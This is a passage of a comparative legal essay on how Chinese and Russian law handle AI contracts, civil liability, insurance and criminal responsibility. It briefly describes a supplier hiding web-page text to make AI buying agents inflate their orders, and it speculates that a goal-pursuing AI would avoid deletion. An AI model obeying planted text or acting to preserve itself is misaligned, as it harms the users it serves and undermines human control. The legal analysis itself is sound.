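Zhai, in *Autonomous systems*, concludes that the legal status of such systems, the validity of their contracts and their unexpected outputs need no special legal regime. On this approach, the order counts as the bookshop's own. The owner can try to have it revoked as a mistake, or claim against the agent's provider if the software ignored the limit. The loss falls first on the owner, which seems right because she chose to use the agent and could set the limit, while the supplier could not see it.

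*Private Law Regulation of the Autonomous Trading Behavior of Artificial Intelligence* takes the opposite view, treating the AI as an "electronic legal person" that can make genuine declarations of intent within a specific field. Outside that field, a contract has no settled effect until the AI's legal representative approves it. The AI would in principle pay for breaches from its own property, and a court could also order the AI to be corrected or destroyed. The supplier would therefore need to check the buyer's field and whether it owned any property before contracting.

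*Rethinking on Establishing the Legal Subject Status of Artificial Intelligence*, which proposes guardians for AI agents, rejects the theory that the agents are their users' representatives. But the guardian model has a flaw when applied to contracts. Under Article 145 of the Civil Code, a child's larger purchases need the guardian's consent, to protect the child. An AI agent does not need this protection, so the rule would benefit the bookshop instead. The owner could wait to see how the price of paper moved, then approve the order if it rose or refuse if it fell. The supplier could withdraw before she decided or demand an answer within thirty days, but while the order was pending, she could still gain from a price rise without risking a loss from a fall.

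Taiwan, whose civil law is separate from the mainland's, has a neater solution. *Liability Disputes and Legal Risks of Generative AI Agents*, a blog article on nomorelaw, describes how Taiwanese scholars apply the German idea of a "blank declaration" to contracts that AI makes. A person who signs a blank form and gives it to someone else to complete is generally bound by what that person writes, unless the recipient knew that it went against instructions. A user who switches on a buying agent has done much the same. On this view, the order binds the bookshop although nobody there wanted 4,000 yuan's worth of paper. But if the owner's agent had passed the 300-yuan limit to the supplier's system, the supplier could not hold her to the larger order.

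The theory works less well when someone manipulates the agent. A dishonest supplier might hide text on its web page that causes buying agents to multiply their orders. Chinese law lets a deceived party have a contract revoked, but the agent's owner never saw the page, so a court would have to decide whether misleading her software counts as misleading her, though intuitively it does.

The Supreme People's Court has not settled any of this. *Supreme Court Issues First Rules for AI Disputes* (Liu Yan, 2026) lists the five parts of the court's Opinions, which deal with wrongful harm, intellectual property, procedure and crime. The only contracts on the list are technology contracts. For now, judges can draw on the E-Commerce Law, the Civil Code and the Hangzhou court's reasoning. Legislators could also borrow from the United Nations' model law on automated contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025)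 has published in Chinese.

### The Russian rules

Russian law also lets people make contracts through machines without treating the machines as parties. The oldest rule concerns vending machines. Under Article 498 of the Civil Code, the contract exists once the buyer does what is necessary to get the goods, and the seller is whoever runs the machine.

Since October 2019, Article 309 has also covered what lawyers call smart contracts, meaning agreements that a program carries out by itself. The parties may agree that an information system will perform an obligation when a certain event happens, without any further expression of will from them. For example, an insurer might agree to pay a traveller automatically if airport data show that her flight was more than three hours late. Because the parties agree to the terms beforehand, the article helps little when a program chooses the terms or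 the other party.

Filipova and Koroteev's "electronic agent", a program with a few legal capacities of its own, is still only a proposal. The closest thing in practice is the trading robot that Uvarkin describes. Its trades legally count as the client's, so the concept of an electronic agent has not been necessary there.

For a sales bot, a Russian judge could start from Article 182, under which a representative's authority may be evident from the setting, as with a shop assistant or a cashier. A bot cannot be a representative, but a court could apply the rule by analogy under Article 6, since the customer is likewise dealing with whatever the shop has put in front of her. Under Article 178, a party can have a deal annulled over an obvious slip, but the court may refuse if the other side could not have noticed it with ordinary care. So a shop should be able to have the sale annulled if its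 bot sells a 70,000-rouble phone for 70 roubles, but probably not if the bot takes off 10%.

Liang would probably have lost in a Russian court too, at least on the promise. Under Article 435, an offer must express its maker's intention to be bound if the other side accepts, and a company that runs a general chatbot does not intend to be bound by whatever sums the chatbot mentions. His claim for harm would have been a little easier, since a Russian defendant normally has to disprove fault, but he would still have had to show a loss.

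## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Liang's claim over the imaginary campus failed partly because he could not show any loss. When an AI system runs over someone's foot or shuts down a factory, the loss is obvious, and the dispute is about who should bear it. The victim bears it unless the law makes a developer, an operator, a user or an insurer pay. A rule that spares developers may therefore leave the loss with someone who never chose to use the system.

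### Fault as the Chinese default

Since September 2026, Chinese judges have followed Article 3 of the SPC Opinions, applying the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code unless a statute expressly provides for strict liability or presumed fault. The Hangzhou court had already applied the fault rule before then.

Article 3 also lists the factors judges weigh when they look for fault. They consider the setting in which people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, what risks it poses, and how widely those risks extend. They also consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

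The court attached no weights to these factors, and some of them could count either way. Under Article 3, a judge could find that a company releasing a highly autonomous agent must take extra care because nobody will be watching it, or that the company is less to blame because greater autonomy makes the agent's actions harder to foresee. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *Fastening AI's "Seat Belt" through the Courts*, welcomes the Opinions as a whole but thinks the standard for judging fault is still hard to apply.

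According to Zhao, the court reasoned that heavy liability at an early stage of the industry could discourage innovation. In CCTV News' *A "Yardstick" for AI Disputes* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University recalls that the main controversy during drafting was whether rules would hold back the technology. He likes the fault rule because a company that has done nothing wrong does not have to pay.

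The policy argument mattered less than this suggests, because strict liability in China needs a statute and the Opinions are not one. According to *Technology Is Not an "Exemption Card"*, the drafters thought the Code required different rules for different settings. The concern for innovation matters more in borderline cases, where judges decide whether a chatbot is a "product" or whether a warning was adequate. But in those cases, members of the court's adjudication committee, which reviewed the draft, wanted judges to restrain developers' drive for profit and insisted that companies could not take the gains without the responsibility.

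Hong Wu (2026) had made the academic case for the same default in January, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*. Wu's main claim is that the label "high-risk" cannot justify strict liability by itself, because legal risk is different from mere danger. This seems right for products such as recruitment software, which a regulator may call high-risk because it could treat applicants unfairly. Careful design and testing can prevent much of that unfairness, so it makes sense for liability to depend on whether the company was careful. The claim is less persuasive for machines that occasionally injure people even when everyone takes reasonable care. That remaining danger is the usual reason for making motorists strictly liable, and it exists whether or not a regulator calls the machine high-risk.

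Wu accepts that victims struggle to prove fault, and would help them through transparency duties and the disclosure of evidence instead of presuming fault more widely. The court took a similar approach. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *Translating the Rules*, explains that judges can collect or preserve evidence that a party cannot reach. If a company holds electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it, the court may treat the other side's claim about the data as true. This helps victims when the company holds the logs, but not when the logs show that everybody behaved sensibly.

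Zhu Xiaofeng deals with another gap, where nobody can tell who caused the error. For example, a chatbot may invent a criminal record, and it may be unclear whether the user's prompt or the provider's model caused the error. Zhu would apply Article 1254 of the Civil Code by analogy. Under that article, when an object falls from a building and investigators cannot find out who dropped it, the residents who might have done so share the compensation. Zhu would have the provider and the user share it. This would give the victim some compensation, but it could also make an innocent user pay for a flaw in the model. It would be fairer to hold missing records against the provider, which is usually better placed to keep records that would show the cause.

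### Harmful text and defective machines

The notice rule in Article 7 of the Opinions, which covers text that violates someone's reputation or privacy, comes from platform law. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, a website that promptly removes a user's post after the victim complains can avoid liability for it. A notice to an AI provider must include preliminary evidence and proof of the victim's identity.

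The drafters thought AI providers and platforms were similar enough to justify this. Sun points out that they had to adapt the rule because a platform stores the offending post at an address, while a model generates the text when someone asks. The victim therefore does not need to supply a web address, and the provider has to stop generating the content or block the prompts that lead to it.

Verifying that a model has stopped making an accusation is harder than verifying that a post has been deleted. A model that no longer calls a man a bomber when someone asks about his career may still do so when someone asks about explosions, and he cannot see other people's chats. A more basic problem with comparing chatbots to platforms is that the law excuses a platform largely because somebody else wrote the post. When a chatbot makes up an accusation unprompted, there is no other author to sue.

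However, if a user deliberately prompts the model to produce harmful output, Article 7 makes the user liable. The provider becomes jointly liable only if it ignores a notice, and Article 1195 limits that liability to the additional damage that follows. Wu would not let providers rely automatically on the platform rule, even when a user's conduct directly caused the harm.

Product liability, a statutory exception to the fault rule, applies to physical products, and the court confirmed that this includes products with AI in them, such as self-driving cars. According to Sun, judges deciding whether such a product is defective consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has.

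Under Article 41 of the Product Quality Law, however, the manufacturer is not liable if the defect did not exist when the product went on sale, or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Both defences suit AI developers well. For example, a robot mower that learns a garden's layout and drives through the neighbour's hedge a year later may have had no defect when it left the factory.

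Generative AI that produces only information stays under the fault rule, even in medicine and finance. Sun writes that such uses raise the standard of care without changing the type of liability. An insulin pump that gives a wrong dose would thus fall under product liability, while a chatbot that recommends the same dose would fall under the fault rule. The distinction is defensible because a patient can check advice before acting on it but cannot check what a pump is doing under his skin. This defence fails for AI agents that act directly on other computers. An agent that wipes a firm's accounts has no physical body, yet nobody can check its output before the damage occurs.

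*Updating the Legislation on AI Product Liability* (2024) takes the opposite view, arguing that a product need not be tangible and that some AI output could qualify. It also proposes presuming causation in some form and restricting the defence for undiscoverable defects, for instance by making companies monitor their systems after release. These proposals would move much of the loss from victims to companies. They would need legislation, since the Opinions cannot change the Product Quality Law.

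### Crashes with driver assistance

The most common AI accidents in China may well be car crashes. In a typical case, the car steers and brakes for the driver, then hands back control a second before the impact. National Business Daily's *"Passing the Buck" in an Emergency Is History* (2026) calls this a familiar grey area because the manufacturer could blame the driver, who is supposed to be in charge of such a car at all times.

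*Understanding the Supreme People's Court's New Rules* (An Ranran, 2026) summarises a commentary that the drafters published on the same day as the Opinions. Courts first apply the ordinary traffic rules to divide responsibility among the people in the accident, as if the car had no computer. They then ask what went wrong on the car's side. If a defect in the car caused the crash, the manufacturer or seller pays. If a defect combined with the driver's fault, the victim may sue the driver together with the manufacturer or seller under Article 1172 of the Civil Code "and other provisions".

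Under Article 1172, each defendant pays only its own share, and they pay equally if the court cannot work out the shares. The commentary presents the rule as a benefit to victims, above all when the driver has no money and the insurance is too small, but it overstates the benefit. Suppose a pedestrian's losses are 1,000,000 yuan, and the court assigns 70% to a driver with no money or insurance and 30% to the manufacturer. The manufacturer pays 300,000 yuan, and the pedestrian bears the other 700,000. If he could prove that the defect and the driver's carelessness were each enough to cause the whole injury, Article 1171 would let him claim everything from the manufacturer. The words "and other provisions" permit this claim.

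Shen and Fang both call the rule "shared between human and machine". The phrase is misleading because the company that made or sold the machine pays the machine's share.

Courts may also order manufacturers, sellers and operators to hand over complete driving records when a case requires them. This could matter more to victims than the rule on shares, because a record of the last ten seconds may be the only evidence of what the software did. Ji Xuehong of North China University of Technology, quoted in National Business Daily, would go further and put more of the burden of proof on whoever has more information.

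The Opinions have no corresponding rule for dividing liability when a car is fully self-driving. Zhang Li, dean of law at China University of Political Science and Law, told Yicai that such a car has no driver whose fault could combine with a defect, though its occupants might one day have a duty to supervise it. He added that hardly any of these cars are on the road outside tests and pilot projects. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to parliament in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences committed in self-driving mode. This provision concerns penalties, but a company penalised because its car ran a red light would find it awkward to deny responsibility in a claim for compensation.

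### Free code

Chinese law is more lenient towards people who give software away. People's Court Daily reports that judges should consider the type of open-source licence, its restrictions, the safety measures and how much the supplier disclosed, and should reduce liability where appropriate. A supplier who offers free, open-source code modules and has published their functions and safety risks may escape liability altogether.

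Shen justifies the exemption by arguing that the supplier earns nothing from the code and cannot control what others build with it. Wu concedes that open release may increase misuse but also supports an exemption, limited to systems that are non-commercial and fully open. The limit matters because a large company can give away a model to win customers for its paid cloud service, and it is hard to see why it should then get the same protection as a student who posts a weekend project.

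*Updating the Legislation on AI Product Liability* argues that a separate open-source defence is unnecessary. This is somewhat persuasive, because the ordinary fault rule already protects careful volunteers. An exemption would mostly help suppliers who were careless or who would otherwise face strict liability. Disclosing the risks is also a poor substitute for compensating an injured passer-by who never read the disclosure.

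The scope of the exemption is also uncertain. The rule is in the intellectual property part of the Opinions, so a judge might not apply it to a personal injury. It is also unclear whether a model's trained weights count as a "code module". Article 2 directs courts in general terms to consider the differences between open and closed models, including how far developers can control them, but Fang still lists the boundary of the exemption among the points that need clearer rules.

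### Russia's source of increased danger

A Russian judge has more freedom than a Chinese one to impose strict liability, because the list of dangers in Article 1079 of Russia's Civil Code is not exhaustive. In a ruling of 26 January 2010, the plenary session of Russia's Supreme Court allowed courts to add other activities that make harm more likely because humans cannot fully control them.

Sukhanov thinks AI clearly meets this test, so whoever lawfully holds the system should pay for harm to third parties, including accidental harm that no care could have prevented. He would apply this rule to companies that operate AI systems and services and, under conditions he does not specify, to model developers. He adds that the March 2026 draft supports his view because its principles required people to consider the probability of harm to life, health, property and reputation.

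AI fits one half of the Supreme Court's test well, because nobody can fully predict what a large model will do. The other half, a heightened probability of harm, depends on the use. A program that recommends films is unpredictable but almost harmless. A truck is already a source of increased danger, so classifying its driving software as one too makes little difference to the victim. The classification would matter most for cases in between, such as a delivery robot on a pavement, diagnostic software or an agent that makes payments. Sukhanov's argument is convincing for some of these cases but too broad as a claim about AI in general. His one practical example, a dispute between the Pentagon and the American developer Anthropic, has little to do with injured bystanders.

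Article 1079 also raises the question of who holds a piece of software. A car has one keeper at a time, but a hospital may use a program that one company hosts, built on a model that another company trained. The hospital decides when to use the program, the host can switch it off, and only the developer can change how it behaves. If holding depends on control, the host will usually be the holder, jointly with the developer if the developer keeps updating the model.

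Victims in Russia do not always need to rely on Article 1079. Sukhanov points out that a carrier is liable for lost or damaged cargo under the same rules whether or not the truck has a driver, and the law presumes that the carrier was at fault. Businesses are generally liable for breaking contracts even without fault. In defamation cases, Article 1100 allows a court to award compensation for distress without finding fault, so someone in the lawyer Li's position in Russia could claim it if the judge accepted that the chatbot's owner had spread the false statement.

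### The rise and fall of Article 11

The government's March 2026 draft would have moved Russian law towards fault-based liability. BGP Litigation's *An AI Law in Russia* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, calls this approach "chain" liability because each party would have been responsible for the stage at which it could influence the result. The parties were the developer of the model, the operator of the system, the owner of the service and the user.

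Under Article 11, each of them would have been liable in proportion to its fault. The developer, operator or service owner would have been liable only if it knew or should have known that the harmful result was possible. It would not have been liable if it had taken exhaustive preventive measures and obeyed the law. Users would have been liable if they obtained an unlawful result on purpose or broke the terms of use. Operators and users would also have had a defence if the AI had a hidden defect. An operator that had compensated a victim could have recovered the money from the developer if it proved that the developer's fault had caused the defect.

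Sukhanov's objections are mostly about consistency with the Civil Code. Article 11 began by stating that liability would follow existing legislation and then departed from it. Article 1080 of the Code makes people who jointly cause harm jointly liable, so the victim can demand the whole sum from any of them. Article 11 would have let the victim claim only a fraction from each. Sukhanov also mocks the provision that "investigative actions" would establish what a company knew, since the term belongs to criminal procedure and a civil claimant has no investigator to carry them out.

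He overstates when he writes that the draft contradicted the approach of all modern legal systems, since those systems commonly impose strict liability for cars and other familiar dangers. The dispute is over whether AI is one of these dangers, and China has decided that most AI is not.

BGP Litigation also saw a practical difficulty. To apply the chain, experts would have had to find when something went wrong in the model, and Russia had no case law on such disputes. Claimants who could not identify the link at fault would presumably have gone uncompensated.

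On 23 April 2026, the presidential council on civil legislation declined to support the draft, and the law that the president signed in July has no liability rules of this kind. Sukhanov's preferred rule did not become law either. The Civil Code simply continues to apply, with several consequences:

- A defendant must still prove that it was not at fault, whereas Article 11 had several features that would have made the victim's task harder.
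- People who cause harm together remain jointly liable, and whoever pays can recover contributions from the others under Article 1081.
- A hidden defect is no excuse towards a consumer. Under Article 14 of Russia's consumer protection law, the manufacturer is liable even if the science of the time could not reveal the danger.
- Each court must decide for itself whether a particular use of AI is a source of increased danger, at least until the Supreme Court gives guidance.

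Developers face difficulty because a company that runs pavement robots in Kazan and Perm could be held to strict liability in one city and a fault rule in the other. Under Article 11, the company would at least have known in advance what it had to prove.

### A million roubles of roses

In one example, an AI system controls a boiler that heats several greenhouses. It shuts the boiler down on a frosty night, and a grower loses roses worth 1,000,000 roubles. The grower has no contract with any of the three companies involved: the developer of the model, the operator of the system and the supplier of the sensors.

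Suppose first that nobody was at fault. The companies had tested everything they reasonably could, and no one could have foreseen the combination of readings that caused the failure. Now suppose that all three were careless. The court assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 40% to the operator and 10% to the sensor supplier, but the operator is insolvent and can pay nothing.

| Rule | Nobody at fault | Fault split 50/40/10, 40% party insolvent |
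|---|---|---|
| Fault liability, each pays its share | 0 | 600,000 |
| Fault liability, joint | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Strict liability, joint | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under a fault rule, the grower receives nothing in the first case, even if fault is presumed, because the companies can prove they took care. The presumption changes the result in a third case, where the records are missing and nobody can show whether anyone was careless. A Chinese grower would normally lose that case, and a Russian grower would win.

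When the developer, sensor supplier and operator are all careless, proportional liability gives the victim 500,000 roubles from the developer and 100,000 from the supplier. She bears the insolvent operator's 400,000 share herself. Under joint liability, she can collect the full million from the developer, which must then try to recover the others' shares. Under Article 325 of the Russian Civil Code, the two solvent companies split the missing 400,000 equally, so the developer pays 700,000 and the supplier 300,000. Under Article 519 of the Chinese Civil Code, they would split it in proportion to their shares, and the supplier would pay about 167,000.

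The fault rule appeals to developers because they pay no damages if they have taken proper care. Strict liability removes that protection, but it may cost them less than it seems. If a failure like this hits one greenhouse in 10,000 each year, it costs an average of 100 roubles per greenhouse, which the companies can add to the price. The full loss from one failure could bankrupt a grower. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invest in precautions that a judge would not have thought to require, and to avoid uses where accidents cost more than the system is worth.

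This calculation assumes that failures are rare and scattered. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, so a faulty update could shut down 10,000 boilers on the same night and do 10 billion roubles of damage. Few companies could pay that, so strict liability would bankrupt the developer and leave thousands of growers with compensation for only a fraction of their losses. This is a better argument against unlimited strict liability for AI than the general worry about innovation. It supports caps and insurance more than a fault rule, under which the growers might receive nothing.

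Joint liability is hard on the sensor supplier, which pays three times its share in Russia. Small companies might respond by refusing to join AI projects or demanding guarantees from their partners. But someone has to bear the risk of an insolvent operator. The developer chose to license its model to that operator and could have checked its finances or required it to carry insurance. The grower had no such choice, so it seems fairer to put the risk on the companies. By that standard, the Chinese rule for driver-assistance crashes is too generous to manufacturers, although a manufacturer can fairly reply that it has less choice over its drivers than a developer has over its business partners.

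### Insurance

Strict liability would not get the grower compensated if it fell on the operator alone, because the operator has no money. Russia has dealt with this problem in one area, its experimental legal regimes. These are temporary arrangements under a 2020 law that exempt companies from certain rules while they test a new technology, such as driverless vehicles, under set conditions. Amendments of 8 July 2024 require participants to insure their liability for harm to other people's life, health or property, including harm from the use of AI. When such harm occurs, the responsible authority sets up a commission to establish how it happened.

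The commission's findings could help victims, who rarely have the means to investigate an AI system. The insurance covers only the participant's liability, so if the participant owes nothing, the insurer owes nothing. This hardly matters for a driverless truck, because the keeper of a vehicle is strictly liable anyway. But if a participant disproves fault for harm caused by diagnostic software, the patient may be left with no claim and so no insurance payment. A fund that paid victims directly, like the one some supporters of electronic persons have proposed, would not have this gap.

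The duty also ends when the experiment ends. A company that offers the same system commercially, outside any such regime, has no general obligation to insure it merely because it uses AI, although a vehicle owner must still buy ordinary motor insurance.

Zhang Wei's *Can Traditional Insurance Cover AI Risks?* (2026), written for the law firm Han Kun, finds no mature, specialised insurance for AI liability in China, although several ministries have called for better insurance of technology risks. Some large international insurers now exclude losses from AI altogether, but Zhang knew of no public case in which a Chinese insurer had refused a claim for that reason.

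These exclusions give some support to the court's caution about strict liability. If developers cannot buy cover, a single large judgment could bankrupt a small company and leave its victims without full compensation. But a fault rule produces fewer claims, so insurers have less reason to develop the product. Compulsory insurance for a few dangerous uses, with a fixed maximum payment, would give insurers customers and accident data. Russia's experimental regimes are testing part of this idea on a small scale, and the number and size of the resulting claims would help other lawmakers estimate its cost.

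## Criminal responsibility and AI

Compensation moves a loss from one party to another, and strict liability does so regardless of anyone's state of mind. An insurer can pay for the damage a person causes, but it cannot serve that person's prison sentence. Criminal law normally convicts people only if they acted intentionally or, for some offences, negligently, and it assumes that punishment means something to the person punished. A statute could give an AI system a bank account and order it to pay damages, but it is much harder to see how a statute could make the system guilty of a crime.

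Chinese and Russian law both define intent by a person's state of mind. Under Article 14 of China's Criminal Law, someone acts intentionally if he knows that his act will harm society and wants the harm or lets it happen. Article 25 of the Russian Criminal Code is similar, and Russian textbooks describe guilt as the offender's mental attitude to the act and its consequences. Article 5 of the Russian code forbids punishing anyone who caused harm without guilt.

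### Liu Xianquan's criminal robot

Liu Xianquan, of East China University of Political Science and Law, is the leading Chinese advocate of holding some future machines criminally responsible. In *Changes in Criminal Responsibility in the Age of AI* (2019), he argues that responsibility should rest with whoever or whatever has the power to decide. An ordinary robot, such as a cash machine, carries out its program. "Weak" AI learns from data but stays within limits that people have set. "Strong" AI, which does not exist yet, would decide and act from its own consciousness and will. Liu puts the "human" element at 10–30% in ordinary robots, 50–70% in weak AI and over 90% in strong AI, but does not explain how to measure it.

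Liu argues that even a cash machine has enough of a mind to affect which crime a human has committed. Someone who withdraws money with another person's card deceives the machine, so he commits fraud. In 2006 Xu Ting used his own card to take about 170,000 yuan from a faulty machine when he had about 170 yuan in his account. Liu calls this theft, because exploiting a breakdown is like taking money from a person who is mentally ill. By the same logic, a supplier who tricks an AI buying agent with hidden text would commit fraud.

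Liu argues that only people should be punished for harm involving weak AI. A developer who builds a robot to commit crimes is guilty of an intentional crime, and so is a user who knows the robot's purpose. If the developer carelessly leaves a defect and the user deliberately exploits it, the user is guilty of an intentional crime and the developer of a negligent one. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, Liu considers it an accident and would punish no one.

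His more controversial proposal concerns a strong AI that acts outside its program. Suppose a household robot decides, against its makers' intentions, to poison a neighbour. Liu thinks it would be wrong to treat the robot as its designer's tool, because it could perceive what it was doing, judge the act by the moral and legal rules in its program, and choose not to do it. He adds that China's Criminal Law of 1997 punishes companies, and that the robot would be more like a human than a company is, since a company has no will apart from its members'.

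Liu bases his list of punishments on those for humans. A court could delete the data that a strong AI without a body had used to commit a crime, which he compares to cutting off a murderer's hands. It could also alter the program so that the AI could act only under human control, or delete the program, the equivalent of the death penalty. A robot could lose its freedom of movement while people re-educated it by loading ethical and legal rules into it. If that failed, they would destroy it. Fines would become possible if the law ever let robots own property.

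Some of Liu's critics object that robots have no life, liberty or property for China's existing punishments to take away. Liu replies that the law should decide what counts as a crime before deciding how to punish it. The 1979 Criminal Law left out companies partly because nobody can imprison one, and legislators later solved the problem by fining the company and punishing the people responsible. Liu argues that they could design new punishments for robots too.

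This reply shows that a legislature could write the list, but not that the items on it are punishments. Courts in both countries can already confiscate equipment that an offender owned and used for a crime, and they do so without treating the equipment as an offender. Altering the program, Liu says, would also remove the robot's independent ability to understand and control its conduct, which is the ability that made it a criminal subject. The altered robot would therefore no longer be an offender that could learn from the punishment.

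Other critics dismiss the subject as speculation. Liu answers that it is safer to believe in strong AI than not to. If it never comes, lawyers will have worried for nothing, but if it comes unannounced, humans may already have lost the ability to control it. However, a robot that humans cannot control will not submit to a court, so the argument supports strict rules for developers better than it supports a criminal code for machines. Yu Chong, of China University of Political Science and Law, complains in an article on criminal compliance and AI that a preoccupation with "science-fiction" criminal law has led scholars to neglect data security and the regulation of algorithms. Yu wants courts to judge the developer's conduct, and wants criminal law to push companies to check their own data and algorithms before anything goes wrong.

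### Whether punishment would mean anything

Ye Liangfang of Zhejiang University thinks most of Liu's opponents concede too much by saying that present AI cannot be a criminal but leaving open whether future AI could be. In *Is AI a Qualified Subject of Criminal Responsibility?* (2019), Ye argues that no AI could ever be a criminal, because it will never have free will, feelings or a human kind of understanding.

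Ye's argument about understanding is outdated. He wrote that machines succeed only in single fields and by brute calculation, with no route to general ability, but general-purpose models now write software, draft contracts and discuss poetry. His argument about will depends partly on the example of a self-driving car that does not move until somebody starts it. Starting a system does not determine everything it does afterwards.

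Ye argues that threatening to punish an AI without feelings is pointless, whatever the AI can do. He starts from Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Feuerbach, who held that punishment prevents crime by threatening more pain than the crime brings pleasure. An AI that feels neither cannot fear deletion. He applies the same reasoning to the medieval courts in western Europe that tried pigs, rats and beetles, since no rat connected the trial with the barley it had eaten. Punishing a company works, he thinks, because the fine falls on shareholders, who can feel it and may then improve how the company is run.

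Deterrence may require less than Ye supposes. Even without feelings, a system that pursues a goal and can predict that deletion would prevent it from reaching that goal has a reason to avoid whatever leads to deletion. The threat of deletion could then change its behaviour, but its developer could also change it by retraining the system before it hurts anyone. Retribution is a harder case because it is difficult to say what a machine would deserve if nothing matters to it.

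Newer models have prompted a new version of Liu's position. *The Development of Generative AI and the Emergence of Criminal Capacity* (2024) accepts that systems like ChatGPT are still weak AI, but rejects the idea that they cannot be criminally responsible because they lack a life, a brain or a suitable punishment. It argues that AI may be subject to moral laws as well as natural ones, so lawyers can presume that it may have free will. Some German jurists point out, more simply, that courts do not prove free will in human defendants either, which is a fair point against Ye. But criminal courts usually resolve doubt in the defendant's favour, and the paper's presumption would instead allow a conviction based on a fact that only might be true.

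### Perpetrator, instrument or new offence in Russia

Russian jurists cannot use Liu's comparison with companies, because Russia does not punish companies under criminal law. Under Article 19 of the Criminal Code, only a sane natural person of the required age can be criminally liable, and a company that breaks the law faces administrative fines instead. Holding an AI system criminally liable would therefore require Russia to extend criminal liability beyond natural persons, which it has not done even for companies.

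Some scholars still want to allow for the possibility of holding AI criminally responsible. Mosechkin (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Liability*, examined whether AI could become a new kind of subject of crime. Kufleva (2024), in *The Person Who Has Committed a Crime*, notes that criminal law has never dealt only with people with free will, because lawmakers have also had practical reasons to influence the harmful behaviour of what she calls non-personal subjects.

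In 2019, Zarina Khisamova and Ildar Begishev, two of the most prolific Russian writers on the subject, distinguished four situations in which AI could be involved in a crime: a developer makes a mistake that leads to a crime, a hacker breaks into a system and changes what it does, criminals build a system to commit crimes, or a system that learns by itself makes a decision that would be a crime if a human made it.

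The Criminal Code can deal with most crimes involving AI by treating AI as an instrument. If a gang uses a cloned voice to persuade a pensioner that her grandson needs bail money, the gang has committed fraud, and the software matters no more than the telephone. Kamalova (2020) already counted fraud among the crimes people were committing with AI. Hacking is an offence in itself, and a careless developer may be guilty of causing death by negligence.

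Criminal responsibility is difficult to assign when an AI system makes its own decisions. For such systems, Khisamova and Begishev suggest a special legal personality, which would be an acknowledged legal fiction. Legal fictions work well enough for property, but in criminal law this one would have to supply a mental attitude, because Article 5 of the Russian Criminal Code makes guilt a condition of punishment. Chinese law can attribute a manager's intent to a company, but when an AI system decides for itself, no human has an intent that could be attributed to it.

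Russian legislators have shown more interest in heavier sentences for human offenders. A bill that reached the State Duma in September 2024 proposed higher penalties for defamation, theft, fraud and extortion committed using a person's real or artificial voice or image. In 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development proposed making the use of AI an aggravating factor in several crimes. A fraud victim loses the same amount whether or not the offender used AI, so the best justification is scale, because one gang with a voice model can call thousands of people a day. But a court could measure scale directly by counting the victims. An AI clause would also require judges to decide whether borderline software, such as a spam filter adapted to write spam, counts as AI.

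Lawmakers could also create new offences for developers, but they would have to add them to the Criminal Code, which must contain every Russian criminal prohibition. An offence of releasing a dangerous system without testing it would avoid the question of the machine's mental state and allow prosecution before anyone was hurt. It would, however, need definitions of "dangerous" and "testing" precise enough for engineers to know when they were breaking the law.

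### Zhou Guangquan on unspecified dangers

Careless developers are a more immediate problem than criminal robots. Under Article 15 of China's Criminal Law, a person is negligent if he should have foreseen the harm but carelessly failed to, or foresaw it and wrongly trusted that he could avoid it. It is difficult to decide how specifically he must have been able to foresee the harm. If the law requires him to have been able to foresee the accident in some detail, developers of learning systems will almost never be guilty. Some Japanese scholars required only a sense of unease, and in 1973 a Japanese court relied on such a theory to convict the head of a factory's production section over powdered milk that had poisoned infants with arsenic. Nearly everyone who builds AI feels uneasy about something, so that standard would make nearly every accident a potential crime.

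Zhou Guangquan, of Tsinghua University, seeks a middle position in *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In his view, to be liable, a developer must have been able to foresee a low-level danger, which may be uncertain and impossible to specify in detail. Zhou gives most weight to whether the developer could have avoided the result. Developers have a duty to collect information about risks and use it to build in a systematic plan for eliminating them that is reasonable for the technology of the time. He limits their liability through two older doctrines, which hold that society accepts some danger in return for useful activities and that people may generally rely on others to behave properly.

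Zhou Mingchuan (2025) describes a crash near Handan, in Hebei province, on 20 January 2016, in which a Tesla holding a set speed under its automated driving function hit a road-cleaning vehicle. The car did not detect the vehicle ahead and neither swerved nor slowed. The driver, a man surnamed Gao, died at the scene. A prosecutor could have asked whether anyone at the manufacturer was criminally negligent.

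Under Zhou Guangquan's theory, she would first have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the crash, such as better detection of slow vehicles or an alarm for drivers who look away. If no such precaution was available in 2016, the case would end there. Otherwise she would have to show that the engineers could foresee a car at cruising speed meeting an obstacle that its sensors misread. They would not need to have foreseen a road sweeper in Hebei in January, but a vague fear that automation might go wrong somewhere would not be enough.

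She would then look at what the company knew or should have found out. If it had received reports of cars failing to brake for maintenance vehicles and nobody had read them, it would have breached the duty to collect information. If it had read them and changed nothing, the failure would lie in the prevention plan. The defence would reply that the system required drivers to watch the road and that the company was entitled to rely on Gao to do so. That is a good argument unless the company knew that many drivers did not watch, or its advertising had encouraged them not to. Whether the death was a crime or an accident could therefore depend on documents that only the manufacturer has.

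Zhou's test for foresight rules out very few cases, because anyone who builds a driving system can foresee that it will sometimes misread an obstacle. Guilt will therefore usually depend on whether the prevention plan was reasonable, which judges must decide after somebody has died and the missing precaution looks obvious. Liu Xianquan would convict a designer only for breaching a duty of care set by law or regulations. That gives engineers fairer warning, but regulators write such duties slowly, and the harm may come from something they have not thought of. In China a company cannot be guilty of causing death by negligence, so the prosecutor would have to find the individual who made the decision, perhaps among hundreds of engineers.

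Others are stricter with manufacturers. Wei Chao (2024), writing about fully self-driving cars, holds that a manufacturer that has breached its duty of care cannot defend itself by saying that its algorithm is a black box. The law does not require the manufacturer to have foreseen the exact chain of events. But the car's user may trust the car to obey traffic rules and commits no crime if it does not.

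### Drivers who trusted the car

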